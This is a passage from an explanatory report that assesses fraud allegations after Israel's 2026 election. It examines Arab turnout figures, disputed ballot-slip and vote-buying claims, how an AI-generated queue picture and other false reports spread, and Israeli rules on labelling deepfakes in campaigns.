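| Systematic damage to and theft of its slips | Yashar | Unsupported; the review found no sign of it |
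| Damage to right-wing parties' slips, as a general pattern | Channel 14, shared by Netanyahu | Unsupported; the review found no sign of it |
| No slips at station 45 in Kiryat Ono | Yisrael Beytenu | Contradicted by the committee |
| A Likud slip already in a voter's envelope | Yisrael Beytenu | Probably real and isolated; cause unknown |
| Slips missing or turned over, and an attempt to remove them | People of Israel | Plausible, but unresolved |
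| Slips missing or marked with ink | The Reservists | Plausible, but unresolved; no evidence that Likud was responsible |
| Slips missing at a station in Bnei Brak | Haredi Public Party | Unresolved |
| Missing or mismatched envelopes in Fassuta and Jadeidi-Makr | Likud | The committee said it checked all complaints; findings unclear |

Only the Kiryat Ono claim is close to disproved, and even there the slips may have been missing for a while after the station opened. Yashar and Channel 14 each presented isolated incidents as a nationwide pattern, but the committee's largest check ever found nothing to support either allegation.

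Livne said the committee had a duty to publish its findings transparently. A list of the slip complaints by party and station, with what the lawyers found at each station, could settle many of the remaining cases. It would also let outsiders check whether any party's slips were affected more than its rivals'.

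## Did high turnout in Arab towns point to fraud?

The evidence so far does not point to fraud. Turnout in Arab towns rose by about 24 percentage points, but only to roughly the national level, and Arab citizens had voted at a slightly higher rate in 1996. The police found no evidence that anyone had stolen the election, and the Central Elections Committee found no irregularities that changed the result. Likud's best-supported complaint is that Arab parties' representatives illegally tracked who had voted, which would have helped them bring real voters to the polls.

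### The allegations

Few of Likud's 620 election-day reports from Arab communities described anything that could add a false vote. According to The Jerusalem Post, about a third concerned people recording voters' personal details or passing information out of the polling station. Another 66 concerned slips and envelopes, 26 concerned difficulty checking identities or exercising committee members' authority, and 17 concerned violence or threats. The rest, about half the total, dealt with staffing, campaigning and paperwork.

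Likud then said it had submitted 775 complaints. Sagi Keizler, who runs the party's election-integrity work in Arab communities, accused the committee of ignoring fraud for the sake of high turnout. Likud objected that an instruction from the committee's director-general to prevent overcrowding could weaken identity checks. Hurried staff may well check less carefully, but long queues justified the instruction.

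By mid-afternoon Netanyahu was accusing Arab parties of trying to rig the election by buying votes, the Greek news site iefimerida reported. Ben-Gvir called Arab turnout "crazy", according to Cornwell. The next day Likud declared the election "stolen" and accused Arab parties of bribery, intimidation, violence and forgery. In its statement, Likud did not name any polling stations or give a number of affected votes, according to i24NEWS's *Likud claims election ‘stolen,’ demands probe into alleged voting fraud* (2026).

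Government supporters described turnout at Arab polling stations as "illogical" and treated it as a sign of forgery, bribery or foreign interference. In a post that Kahan reproduced, FakeReporter called these claims unfounded and named the prime minister's son, Yair Netanyahu, as one of their biggest spreaders. FakeReporter did not name the polling stations in the post.

Likud later softened its language. "We're not saying the elections were stolen from us; we're saying investigate," Keizler told the radio station 103FM on 17 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud official alleges thousands of claims of election fraud uninvestigated*. Otzma Yehudit went further and asked the Jerusalem District Court to annul the whole election, citing more than 700 reports, according to Israel National News' *Otzma Yehudit asks court to invalidate elections* (2026).

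### Likud's reasons for suspicion

Keizler argued that oversight by rival parties fails in Arab towns because the committee hires local people. In Kafr Kassem, an Arab city east of Tel Aviv, he said, the station's secretary usually comes from the city, the police officer is an Arab from the Umm al-Fahm station, and the coordinator and guard also live in the city. Likud's representatives there are often outsiders. If local staff are reluctant to challenge a neighbour or write down an objection, the official record may omit irregularities. Likud alleged that staff had refused to record unusual incidents, according to Israel National News' *Likud demands thorough investigation into suspected election fraud* (2026).

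The party also had a plausible account of how the fraud could work. Someone who wants to vote in an absent person's name can use a running list of who has voted to see, late in the day, which names are still safe to use. Likud said it had affidavits describing such tracking at 95 stations, and Keizler said his teams had found people "distributing" leftover votes at the end of the day in previous elections. Together with a very steep rise in turnout, these claims made it reasonable to ask for an inquiry.

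Likud also lacked some of the evidence it needed. It asked for police body-camera footage and records from about 190 stations in Arab communities. Walla reported that Sohlberg let the party see monitoring forms and the lists on which staff cross off voters, but withheld the inspectors' footage. Keizler objected that investigators had not spoken to any complainants.

False votes should show up in the lists on which polling staff crossed off voters. If staff crossed off somebody who was abroad, in hospital or dead on 27 October, someone else probably voted in that person's name. Even a few dozen such names would be much stronger evidence of fraud than a turnout figure. Likud is not known to have produced any, and the appeal it filed on 25 November relied mainly on tracking and breaches of ballot secrecy.

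### How much did turnout rise?

The best figures come from the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Rise in Voter Turnout in Arab Society*, which Arik Rudnitzky wrote a week after the vote. They cover Arab and Druze towns and villages but leave out Arab voters in mixed cities such as Haifa.

| Area | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Arab and Druze localities | 53.2% | about 77% |
| Galilee and the north | 54.2% | 76.2% |
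| The Triangle, a belt of Arab towns beside the West Bank | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Bedouin in the Negev | about 51% | nearly 80% |
| Negev villages without state recognition | about 38% | about 74% |

Turnout in these localities was about 17 points below the national figure in 2022 and about one point below it in 2026. In the north and the Triangle, 644,453 of 838,874 eligible people voted, or about 77%, compared with about 78% in the rest of the country. Turnout among Jews living in Israel was probably higher, because the register includes many citizens who live abroad and cannot vote from there. Even so, the large gap that Tibi described on election day had shrunk a great deal by the time polls closed.

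Arab turnout has varied widely in past elections. It was 79.3% in 1996, about 65% in March 2020 and about 45% a year later, so a rate of 77% is high but possible.

Only very large-scale fraud could explain the rise. If turnout in the north and the Triangle had stayed at its 2022 rates, about 193,000 fewer people would have voted there. Assuming stations of average size, fraud would have had to add roughly 140 false votes at every station in both regions to account for the difference. Rival Arab parties, Likud's representatives and the committee's inspectors would all have had to miss them or keep quiet. Fraud at a few stations is much more plausible, but it would explain very little of the increase.

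Voters' own explanations are more convincing. Al-Monitor's *Arab Israelis proud of high election turnout, uncertain for future* (2026) described Maysa Nasser, a librarian in a northern Arab town, who voted for the first time because of the racism she had felt from the government. Magid (2026) reported similar anger for Reuters in *For Israel's Arabs, record turnout may bring political clout*. Rudnitzky pointed to the government's policies, its members' racist remarks and Arab citizens' growing sense that they were losing influence. In a survey about two weeks before the vote, 78.5% of Arab respondents were pessimistic about the future of democratic government in Israel. The survey fits what the voters said, but it does not prove that anger drove turnout, because pessimism can also keep people at home.

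The rise in Arab-led parties' seats, from 10 in 2022 to 19 in 2026, can also make the surge look more unusual than it was. In 2022 Balad ran alone and missed the threshold, so its nearly 139,000 votes won no seats. In 2026 it ran as part of the Joint List, and the same number of votes would have won about three seats.

### How would ballot stuffing show up?

Ballot stuffing means putting slips in the box on behalf of people who did not vote, which raises both turnout and one party's share. At an imaginary station with 500 registered voters, 300 people vote, 150 for party A and 150 for its rivals. If somebody adds 150 slips for A, turnout rises from 60% to 90% and A's share from 50% to 67%, but the rivals still have 150 votes. When more real voters turn out, the rivals usually gain some votes too. Analysts therefore compare turnout with each party's share across all stations and look for a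 group of stations where both are close to 100%.

This test works poorly in Arab towns, because Arab-led parties already win most of the votes there and would also win most of the extra votes if turnout rose without fraud. Comparing Ra'am with the Joint List would be more useful, since they compete for many of the same voters. If Ra'am's workers had stuffed ballot boxes, its share should be unusually high at the stations where turnout rose most, at the Joint List's expense. But Ra'am could also have produced that pattern by running a better campaign in those places.

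Officials can also compare a station with its neighbours and its own past results, look for too many round numbers, and check whether the number of envelopes matches the number of names crossed off. It is unclear which of these checks the committee used in its six-day review.

Very high turnout at a small station is weak evidence of fraud by itself. Suppose everyone in an area has a 77% chance of voting and decides independently. At a station with 50 registered voters, turnout will reach 90% about once in 60 times. But relatives often go to vote together. If the 50 voters are ten families of five, and each family either votes together or stays at home, the chance rises to nearly 30%. At a station with 500 voters, the chance would be only about one in 1,500 even with families voting together, so 90% turnout there deserves a closer look.

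Unusually high turnout at a polling station may have an innocent explanation, such as a local candidate. Anyone who searches more than a thousand stations for strange figures will find some, even without fraud. Turnout very close to 100% at a big station would be harder to explain, because some people on any register are ill, abroad or recently dead.

Nobody can test that claim station by station without a list of the supposedly illogical stations, but one possible check is to compare a city's turnout with the national figure. In Umm al-Fahm, a large city in the Triangle, turnout was 56.1% by 6pm, already above the final 51.33% in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Arab voter turnout surges past 2022 figures as haredi strongholds lag behind*. National turnout was 55.7% at 4pm, and Druckman (2026) reported in *Arab voter turnout surges as parties projected to nearly double their seats*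 that it was 74.3% at 8pm. It was therefore probably around 65% at 6pm, and Umm al-Fahm was behind the country as a whole.

If Umm al-Fahm finished near the Triangle's average, about 22% of its eligible voters voted in the last four hours, compared with about 13% nationally. Ballot stuffing late in the day could produce that pattern, but so could people voting after work or party workers knocking on doors in the evening. An investigator would first check whether the city had voted late in earlier elections, and then ask a sample of the people whom staff crossed off the voter list after 6pm whether they had voted.

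### Vote-buying and the cash truck

An anonymous Telegram channel called "Israel News Without Censorship" claimed that senior Ra'am figures had brought a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. Kahan, summarising FakeReporter's study, called the story a baseless fiction.

The story was also unlikely. Eight million shekels in 200-shekel notes would fit in a large suitcase. At one note per voter, the money would reach 40,000 people, nearly all of whom would have had to keep the secret. That is somewhat fewer people than the average number of votes per seat.

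Likud claimed in a statement on 28 October that "thousands of envelopes" had held cash alongside Ra'am slips. The only known incident resembling this was the arrest of three people in the Negev, and the case against them soon failed.

The Shin Bet had a broader suspicion, and on 4 November it presented intelligence about large sums from abroad meant to influence the election, possibly involving thousands of people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elections committee finds Israel's election integrity was not compromised*. Sohlberg said that the results would stand even if the suspicions proved true, and that he did not mean to cast doubt on Arab citizens' votes, according to the same paper's *Election results stand even if interference suspicions proven*. Foreign money can pay for advertising or transport without buying votes.

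On 17 November Sohlberg and the Shin Bet's chief, David Zini, announced that there was no evidence of bribes to voters "on a scale that could affect the election results". i24NEWS's *Israel election probe finds no evidence of fraud sufficient to change results* (2026) also reported that the inquiry was moving on to foreign interference and other security matters. The announcement does not rule out a few bribes. But Netanyahu had chosen Zini for the job, so Zini had no obvious reason to protect Ra'am.

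### Hidden cameras and earlier fraud

Likud had tried to collect its own evidence before. On election day in April 2019, its activists took about 1,200 hidden cameras into polling stations in Arab communities. Staff noticed some of the cameras, and police seized a number of them. Likud said they were there to prevent fraud. Sagi Keizler's public-relations firm, Kaizler Inbar, then boasted online that its observers had helped push Arab turnout below 50%.

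Turnout could have fallen because the cameras prevented false votes or because the cameras scared off real voters. The cameras could also have had little to do with it, since the Arab parties had split before that election and some activists had called for a boycott. The footage never produced proof of the widespread fraud that Likud alleged.

Before the next election, in September 2019, the committee's chair, Hanan Melcer, barred party activists from filming and sent official inspectors with cameras instead. Arab turnout rose to about 59%, and then to about 65% in March 2020. The Arab parties had reunited by then, which probably explains much of the increase. Still, if false votes had made up much of Arab turnout, official filming should have made a rise less likely. In 2026 every regular polling station had inspectors.

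Election fraud does happen in Israel. After the 2013 mayoral election in Beit Shemesh, a mostly Jewish city near Jerusalem, police found about 200 identity cards collected so that other people could vote in the owners' names. The mayor had won by fewer than 1,000 votes. A court annulled the result, and he won the rerun. Nobody is known to have found similar physical evidence of impersonation in the Arab towns in 2026.

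### The official findings and Likud's appeal

Police rejected the "stolen election" claim on 28 October for lack of evidence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Police reject Likud claims of 'stolen election'*. They could hardly have examined hundreds of testimonies in a day, so the rejection mostly reflects what they had seen by then and is a weaker guide to what they might find later.

A week later the committee said it had examined every complaint, while Keizler said 1,281 remained unaddressed. Both may have been describing the same work, since lawyers can check a complaint against a station's records without calling the person who made it, and Keizler may not count that as an investigation. A records check would reveal missing envelopes, but probably not a threat or somebody photographing a slip.

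Channel 12 reported on 24 November that the committee had looked at about 800 of Likud's complaints and found around five that warranted further examination. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud appeals election results, seeks reruns at 120 polling stations*, the television report described duplicate complaints and several recordings of the same incident.

The next day, Likud appealed the results at 120 polling stations. It alleged illegal tracking at 95 stations and breaches of secrecy at 53, so at least 28 were on both lists. Ettinger (2026) wrote in *הליכוד הגישה ערעור רשמי על תוצאות הבחירות ב-120 קלפיות* (roughly, "Likud files official appeal against election results at 120 polling stations") that the secrecy claims include unauthorised people going behind the screen and ushers handing out slips at the entrance. Likud asked for new votes at all 120 stations or, failing that, at the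 95 where it alleged illegal tracking.

The tracking claim has a legal basis. In September the Supreme Court barred polling-station representatives from telling their parties who had voted. Walla reported that on 22 October the court also barred them, by two votes to one, from counting voters digitally and sending out the totals in real time. Likud had opposed both restrictions. At a hearing the day before the second ruling, Likud and the state defended sending out the totals as vital for supervising the election and encouraging people to vote, according to a ynet report by Netael Bandel. Likud says it obeyed the rulings and that Ra'am and the Joint List gained an unfair advantage by breaking them. That may be true, but in October Likud itself treated turnout tracking as a normal way to get supporters to the polls, which is very different from a sign of forged votes.

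Avraham Diskin, a political scientist who wrote an expert opinion for Likud's appeal, argued that turnout and voting patterns raised serious suspicions of prohibited activity worth at least three seats. Winning three seats took about 135,000 votes. The 120 stations listed in the appeal probably held little more than 50,000, so Diskin's estimate can be right only if illegal tracking also took place at many stations the appeal does not list.

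The party's smaller claim is easier to defend. The party says that taking 6,679 votes from Ra'am, or about 56 at each of the 120 stations, could move one seat to Shas. Netanyahu's bloc would then have 54 seats, still seven short of a majority. The court has to decide only whether the violations could have affected the results, including the division of seats, not whether they would have changed the government. No ruling on this appeal or on Otzma Yehudit's is known. Even if Likud won the appeal, a rerun would not necessarily remove the 6,679 votes, because the same people could vote for Ra'am again.

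## Who spread the false reports, and how many people saw them?

Most of the measured audience came through Netanyahu's account on X. His two posts of Channel 14 reports probably drew at least two-thirds of the more than three million views that FakeReporter counted. It is unclear how many people those views represent, or how many of those people could vote. Anonymous accounts and a network with suspected links to Iran seem to have reached far fewer people. No comparable figures are known for the opposition's unproven claims.

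### What do three million views measure?

Kahan's summary of FakeReporter's study appeared at 6.40pm on 28 October, less than 21 hours after the polls closed. By then the researchers had collected and checked the posts and added up their views. They could include only claims they already knew to be false or unfounded, so the total leaves out any that were found to be so later.

It is unclear how many items the study covered, how the researchers chose them or when they recorded the view counts. Kahan wrote only that politicians, influencers and media outlets had spread the material. The choice of items strongly affects the total, because one post accounted for more than two million views. Without it, the total would have been about a million.

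X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user does not click on it or read it, and may count the same user again if the post reappears. Telegram counts views differently and includes views of forwarded copies. Adding the two figures would show how many times the posts were displayed, but not how many people saw them.

If the average viewer saw the queue post twice and 30% of its viewers lived abroad, two million views would mean 700,000 viewers in Israel. A foreign share that high is possible because the prime minister has a large following abroad. Even if all 700,000 could vote, they would make up just under a tenth of the electorate. Other reasonable assumptions could halve or double the figure. Some of these viewers would have been critics, or people who looked at the post because they had heard it was fake.

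The count also leaves out some viewers. WhatsApp groups have no public count of screenshot views, and X's figures do not include Channel 14's television audience. It is unclear whether FakeReporter counted Netanyahu's repeated posts of the veiled women that Mendel saw.

### How the queue picture travelled

The picture's origin is unknown. Channel 14's staff may have generated it themselves, found it on social media or received it from an activist, and the channel's share of the blame depends on which it was. The channel had aired doubtful material before. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, reported that during an earlier stage of the fighting with Iran, Channel 14 showed a video of a crowd in Tehran apparently chanting "Bibi joon", or "dear Bibi". FakeReporter later said that AI had generated the chant. This suggests that the channel does little to check material that flatters Netanyahu,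 but it doesn't show that anyone there made the queue picture.

A Channel 14 logo doesn't prove that a post came from the channel either. ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* included a screenshot of an Instagram page that used the channel's profile image to promote a fake investment, with a deepfake of the governor of the Bank of Israel. An impostor is unlikely for the queue picture, because Kahan attributed the report to the channel itself.

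Netanyahu then shared the report on X. The exact time is unclear, but it was no later than 4.47pm if the accusation that Middle East Monitor reported was about this picture and not a second one. Others who shared it included the coalition lawmaker Almog Cohen and the broadcaster Yinon Magal.

Magal is best known for hosting *The Patriots*, a talk show on Channel 14, so the report went from the channel to the prime minister and back to one of the channel's best-known presenters. Someone who followed all three might have thought that three separate sources had confirmed the queue, when all of them were relying on the same report.

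It is also hard to say how many views Cohen and Magal added. X adds views from a repost without comment to the original post's count, but counts views of a quote post separately. Kahan gave one figure for the post and did not divide it between the amplifiers.

Kahan described a "coordinated" scare campaign about Arab turnout. The chain fits that description, but political allies who follow one another often share the same material without anyone organising it. Messages between the people involved, or several accounts publishing the same wording within minutes, would be much better evidence of coordination.

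### The slip report and Channel 14's part in it

The report about spoiled slips also went from Channel 14 to Netanyahu, whose post drew hundreds of thousands of views. He probably shared it earlier in the day than the queue picture. Kahan wrote that the Central Elections Committee had hurried to respond. If that response was the 12.24pm statement, Netanyahu's post was already up by then. No one else prominent is known to have spread this report.

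Tausig (2026) accused Channel 14 of preparing its audience for these claims by blaming political rivals and undermining trust in the committee and its chair. The article, *נתניהו מביא לשיא את הקמפיין השקרי על "גניבת הבחירות"* (roughly, "Netanyahu brings the false 'stolen election' campaign to its peak"), appeared in The Seventh Eye at 3.10pm on election day.

The same site's earlier research does not fully match this account. Persico looked for 11 false narratives in the evening broadcasts of five channels, from 5pm to 11pm, in June and July. Ten of them appeared on every channel, but the claim of election fraud in Arab society appeared only on i24. Channel 14 may have taken up the claim later in the campaign or aired it outside those hours. Tausig was also writing about a broader theme, which included attacks on the committee. Even so, Channel 14 was not the only broadcaster to spread the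 fraud story.

An invented quotation had earlier taken the same route from Channel 14 to the prime minister. Bergman (2026) traced it for ynet in *הציטוט הדרמטי שלא נאמר* (roughly, "The dramatic quote that was never said"). The Iranian general Ahmad Vahidi had supposedly promised that Iran would keep working on nuclear weapons as long as Israel and the United States had them. The quotation started on a dubious Indian account. Channel 14 reported it, Yair Netanyahu repeated it, and his father used it in a speech at Mount Herzl, the national cemetery in Jerusalem. From there it reached Fox News and the account of the US ambassador to the United Nations. It then returned to India, now attributed to the "Israeli media".

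The quotation seemed more credible each time it was passed on, although nobody had confirmed it. Bergman's headline quoted an accusation that someone was running an illegal influence operation. The accusation may be right, but the quotation could also have spread this way through careless copying.

### Posts about real arrests

Netanyahu also posted repeatedly on election day about the arrests of Ra'am activists, according to Channel 12's investigation of 15 November. This account relies on a summary by the Palestinian news agency Safa (2026), *تحقيق يكشف عن تورط مقربين من نتنياهو بـ"هندسة" مزاعم "سرقة" الانتخابات* (roughly, "Investigation reveals involvement of Netanyahu associates in 'engineering' election 'theft' claims"). Safa was translating from Hebrew and gave the wrong name for Mansour Abbas's party, so its finer details need some caution.

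According to Safa, a member of Netanyahu's staff complained to the police commissioner's office about the activists on 26 October. A police intelligence officer spoke to the staff member's source the same day. The next morning, 14 officers raided the homes of three activists, one of them a doctor from Rahat. Netanyahu could then cite the raids as if they were independent support for the suspicion, although the tip had come through his own office. The office says it only passed on a contact.

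The arrests happened, so a fact-checker that afternoon could not have called a post about them fabricated. FakeReporter finished its count more than two weeks before Channel 12's broadcast. The posts may have misled as many people as the queue picture did, but no view figures are known for the posts.

### Telegram, an old rumour and Shiri Bibas

The remaining items came from less prominent sources. The anonymous Telegram channel behind the cash-truck story had 123,000 followers. The number of people who saw the story may have been higher or lower, since many followers may have missed it and other people may have seen it through forwards.

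An X account called "Melukadim News" falsely claimed that Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze, had instructed the community to vote for Likud. Tarif had once thanked Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria, and somebody turned that old message into an endorsement. Fact-checkers had already debunked the story before the account repeated it. *Melukadim* means "united" and shares a root with "Likud", but that does not show that the party runs the account.

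The study also included posts that used the likeness of Shiri Bibas. Hamas-led attackers abducted her and her two small sons from Kibbutz Nir Oz in October 2023, and all three died in captivity. Their deaths affected Israelis in every political camp. It is unclear who published the posts, what the posts urged people to do, or whether the images were made with AI.

| Item | Known route | Reported reach | Role of AI |
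|---|---|---|---|
| Queue in Sakhnin | Channel 14, Netanyahu, then Cohen, Magal and others | More than 2 million views | Generated the picture |
| Spoiled right-wing slips | Channel 14, Netanyahu | Hundreds of thousands of views | None known |
| Truck full of cash | Anonymous Telegram channel | Channel has 123,000 followers | None known |
| Tarif's supposed endorsement | "Melukadim News" on X | Not known | None known |
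| Likeness of Shiri Bibas | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Network linked to Iran | Not known | Not known | Not known |

If the total was only slightly above three million, the last four items together had well under a million views. They may still have mattered to particular groups. For instance, a false instruction from Tarif would interest Druze voters far more than anyone else.

### How strong is the link to Iran?

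The public evidence is limited. Kahan's introduction mentions a "suspicion" of Iranian interference, while the first paragraph refers more firmly to network infrastructure "linked to Iran". Neither passage includes what the accounts posted or how the researchers made the connection to Iran.

Investigators usually combine several clues to link accounts to Iran. The accounts may have appeared on the same day, posted identical text, posted during Tehran office hours or made language mistakes typical of Persian speakers. They may share a web address or server with an operation that a platform or government has already attributed to Iran. Platforms can also see where users log in, but outside researchers generally cannot. "Infrastructure" suggests a technical link, but it could mean anything from a shared server to accounts that repost one another.

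Even a good technical match may not identify who controls the accounts now. On 22 October the newspaper Haaretz reported that dozens of bots built to undermine the Iranian government were spreading propaganda for Netanyahu and Likud, according to an Al Jazeera article republished in Dominican Republic Post's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026). Someone who looked only at those bots' history could easily have misjudged their new purpose. Accounts can also change hands, and a contractor may work for more than one client.

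FakeReporter has relevant experience and has been careful in at least one similar case. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported the group's view that an account that had shared a misleading image "appeared to be linked" to an Iranian operation. In July, Feuer (2026) described a study by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute of networks from Iran, Russia and Qatar. Five days before the vote, Guterzon (2026) covered another report, which mapped Iranian efforts alongside the Russian operation Doppelgänger and Isnad, a network identified with the Muslim Brotherhood.

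Iran therefore had the means and had tried before, so the suspicion is plausible. But its earlier operations are only background evidence about who ran a particular set of accounts on 27 October. The link should count as suspected until FakeReporter or a platform publishes the accounts and the reasons for connecting them to Iran.

Even a confirmed link to Iran would not show which side it wanted to help. Al-Monitor reported that foreign campaigns target voters across the political spectrum, from settlers in the West Bank to Arab citizens, and may aim only to deepen existing divisions. No known evidence connects the Iranian network to Channel 14's reports or Netanyahu's posts.

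### Did the opposition's claims get the same treatment?

Every item in Kahan's summary with a clear political slant either favoured Likud or cast suspicion on Arab voters and parties. The summary does not mention Yashar's allegation of sabotage or Together's general claim about Likud's tracking app, a claim the committee had rejected.

Yashar's complaint had much the same weakness as Channel 14's slip report, so a study that lists one as false should also list the other or explain why it doesn't.

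This may be because Yashar made its allegation in a complaint to the committee, the proper place for such a concern, and journalists reported it as a complaint, while Netanyahu posted his claim directly to the public with a picture that seemed to prove it. FakeReporter also concentrates on what circulates online, and its researchers may have found few posts repeating Yashar's claim. But Yashar's spokesperson also spoke publicly about people trying to steal the election, so the party did more than privately request clean slips.

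Without view counts, we cannot tell whether Yashar's claim reached nearly as many people as Netanyahu's. News sites in Hebrew and English carried it on election morning, and some readers will have remembered the accusation but not the committee's reply. A fair comparison would count posts that repeated Yashar's claim, including those by opposition politicians and sympathetic journalists, over the same hours and on the same platforms as for Netanyahu's.

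Parties may differ in how much false material they spread, so an uneven list does not prove bias. In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) examined 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries and checked the links in them against ratings of news sites' reliability. Radical-right populist parties were the most likely to share unreliable sources. This finding is weak evidence about Israel's election day, when the disputed material was largely pictures and party statements rather than links to news sites.

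Netanyahu's opponents also had AI videos on X. The article in Dominican Republic Post described videos that showed him confronting his alleged failures before the attack of 7 October 2023. These videos attacked Netanyahu and were not false reports about voting, so they don't fill the gap in FakeReporter's list.

### The image generator or the prime minister?

Netanyahu's standing probably did more than the picture to spread the report. He already had a large audience, and his ballot-slip post drew hundreds of thousands of views with what was probably an ordinary photograph. The Vahidi quotation reached an American television network without a picture.

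Brennen, Simon and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older study, *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020), which examined 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people accounted for 20% of the claims but 69% of the social media engagement. The sample contained no deepfakes. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already spread, so these percentages may not hold for misinformation in general.

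More recent work suggests that AI generation plays a larger role in how false posts spread. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated posts with other misleading posts in a set of more than 91,000 that users had flagged through X's Community Notes. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were still more likely to go viral, so an AI-generated picture can spread widely without a prime minister sharing it. However, the AI-generated posts were slightly less believable on average, and many were entertainment. A plain picture of people waiting to vote might not go viral on its own.

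The Sakhnin picture attracted attention for more than its subject. It came with a claim about unusual crowding in an Arab town, and the person who shared it was asking his supporters to act on that claim. EconoTimes, which reported the Joint List's accusation, illustrated another election story that day with an AI-generated image of voters approaching a ballot box in Jerusalem, but it labelled the image, and the scene was harmless.

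Netanyahu's queue post drew at least twice as many views as his slip post, and perhaps ten times as many. The AI picture may have helped, but the subject may have too, since Likud had spent months warning about Arab political power. The time of posting and the help of Cohen and Magal could also explain part of the gap. A better test of the picture's effect would compare the queue post with Netanyahu's other posts about Arab turnout that day, such as the one with the real photograph of Tibi beside a bus. It would also help to know how many people had seen Channel 14's report before Netanyahu shared it.

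The image generator mainly supplied what looked like evidence. Channel 14 could have reported long queues in words, and in some towns it would have been right. The picture made it look as if a photographer had seen the queues. An old photograph with a new caption could have had the same effect, and Netanyahu's picture of veiled women may have been one.

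## What could authorities, fact-checkers and platforms do, and what did they do?

Israeli law probably required a label on Netanyahu's queue picture, and the chair of the Central Elections Committee could have ordered him to delete the post. Nobody is known to have asked for such an order, and the chair had taken weeks to decide similar cases earlier in the campaign. The committee answered several claims about polling stations within hours, but the first known independent check of the picture came out after the polls had closed.

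### The 1959 law and Bennett's complaint

Section 13 of the 1959 Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law forbids a party to campaign in a way that causes "unfair interference" with another party's campaign. "Propaganda" is the usual Hebrew legal term for campaigning and does not imply falsehood. The section does not mention lies, but chairs of the Central Elections Committee have applied it to fabrications that would almost certainly deceive voters.

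Section 17B lets people petition the chair for an order, but they must first write to the publisher. *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, an article by the Israeli law firm S. Horowitz, mentions a petition that Noam Sohlberg, the current chair, dismissed because the other side had received no such notice. If the publisher refuses to act, the petitioner files the case, the publisher replies, and the chair decides. The chair can order the post removed while considering the case, order it removed permanently at the end, and make the loser pay costs.

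In the first well-known deepfake case, in 2021, Yair Lapid's party petitioned against Facebook Israel and an association called Yes to Peace over a video in which a fake Lapid gave an election speech. Justice Uzi Vogelman defined a deepfake as content good enough to convince a reasonable viewer that somebody had said or done something they had not. He also warned of a wider loss of trust, asking, "If everything can be faked, why believe anything at all?"

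In January 2026, Omer Benjakob wrote in Haaretz about the old law and about a demonstration deepfake of Sohlberg, the judge who would hear the next cases.

Naftali Bennett soon tested the law against Likud, after the party's X account posted a doctored picture of him celebrating with Arab leaders, their clasped hands raised. Bennett called it a "malicious forgery" and complained to the police, according to The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon*. He also petitioned Sohlberg, apparently over the same picture.

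Sohlberg ordered Likud to remove the picture from every platform. Bennett had no evidence that AI had produced it, but Sohlberg held that a convincing fake can break section 13 whatever software its maker used. A clear notice that the scene was not real might have changed the ruling. Sohlberg refused Bennett's request that Likud publish a correction, partly because Bennett had waited a week to petition and partly because a correction might revive the story and serve the propaganda again. He also declined to order labels for AI-generated material in general, saying the Knesset should have the chance to regulate it first.

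### The labelling rules

Eitan Ginzburg, an opposition Knesset member who also sat on the committee, had already asked Sohlberg to adopt safeguards, according to Ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling put Israel's 2026 election integrity to the test*. Ginzburg's bill proposed harsher penalties and labels on AI-made election notices. It would also have made advertisers on social networks disclose where their accounts were located.

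In July the Knesset passed a broader elections law that included a labelling duty. Israel National News credited the Central Elections Committee with initiating the law, while the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il credited Simcha Rothman, the coalition lawmaker who chaired the Knesset's law committee. The labelling duty, section 2A2 of the 1959 law, expires a year after election day.

The lawyer Yaron Meiri quoted the new section in a warning letter of 29 July. The section covers pictures, video and sound that show a person, place, event, document or object, could pass for an original recording, and were created or substantially edited digitally. Any "person" who publishes election propaganda of this kind must state "clearly and prominently" that the content is not an original recording. Meiri took "person" to include individuals posting from their own accounts.

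Sohlberg's detailed rules took effect on 26 July. According to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, a publisher can use either a written notice or one of two official symbols, one for digital creations and the other for altered recordings. On a picture, the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's height or 10 points, whichever is greater. A video must show the notice throughout, and a sound recording must have a spoken one at the beginning and end.

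The committee said content made with AI needs a label only if viewers might mistake it for authentic documentation, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*. An obvious cartoon is therefore exempt, even if it is insulting.

The rules are much less specific about punishment. The Yeshiva World reported only that publishers who fail to label "could be considered in violation of the law", and Ravia and Hammer mention no fine. The 1959 law has criminal penalties, but it is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used them over an unlabelled AI picture. In the known cases, the losing side had to delete its post and pay a few thousand shekels in costs.

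### How fast did the system work before the vote?

Yashar brought the case that made Sohlberg's approach clear. Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister and leader of the Religious Zionist Party, had posted an AI-generated video in which Gadi Eisenkot shook hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, and Mansour Abbas then joined them. The video also replaced an Israeli flag with a Palestinian one, according to The Jerusalem Post.

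The video had a caption saying it had been edited with AI. Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) reported that Sohlberg decided this was not enough, because Facebook's display made it likely that many users would miss the caption. He found that the video falsely suggested political ties between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas, and ordered Smotrich and his party to delete it from all their accounts. Meiri put the costs at 10,000 shekels.

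The ruling came on the day the labelling rules took effect, and it limits the protection a label offers. A publisher who follows the rules is presumed to have met the disclosure duty, but Ravia and Hammer noted that the rules do not replace other legal requirements, so a correctly labelled fake might still break section 13.

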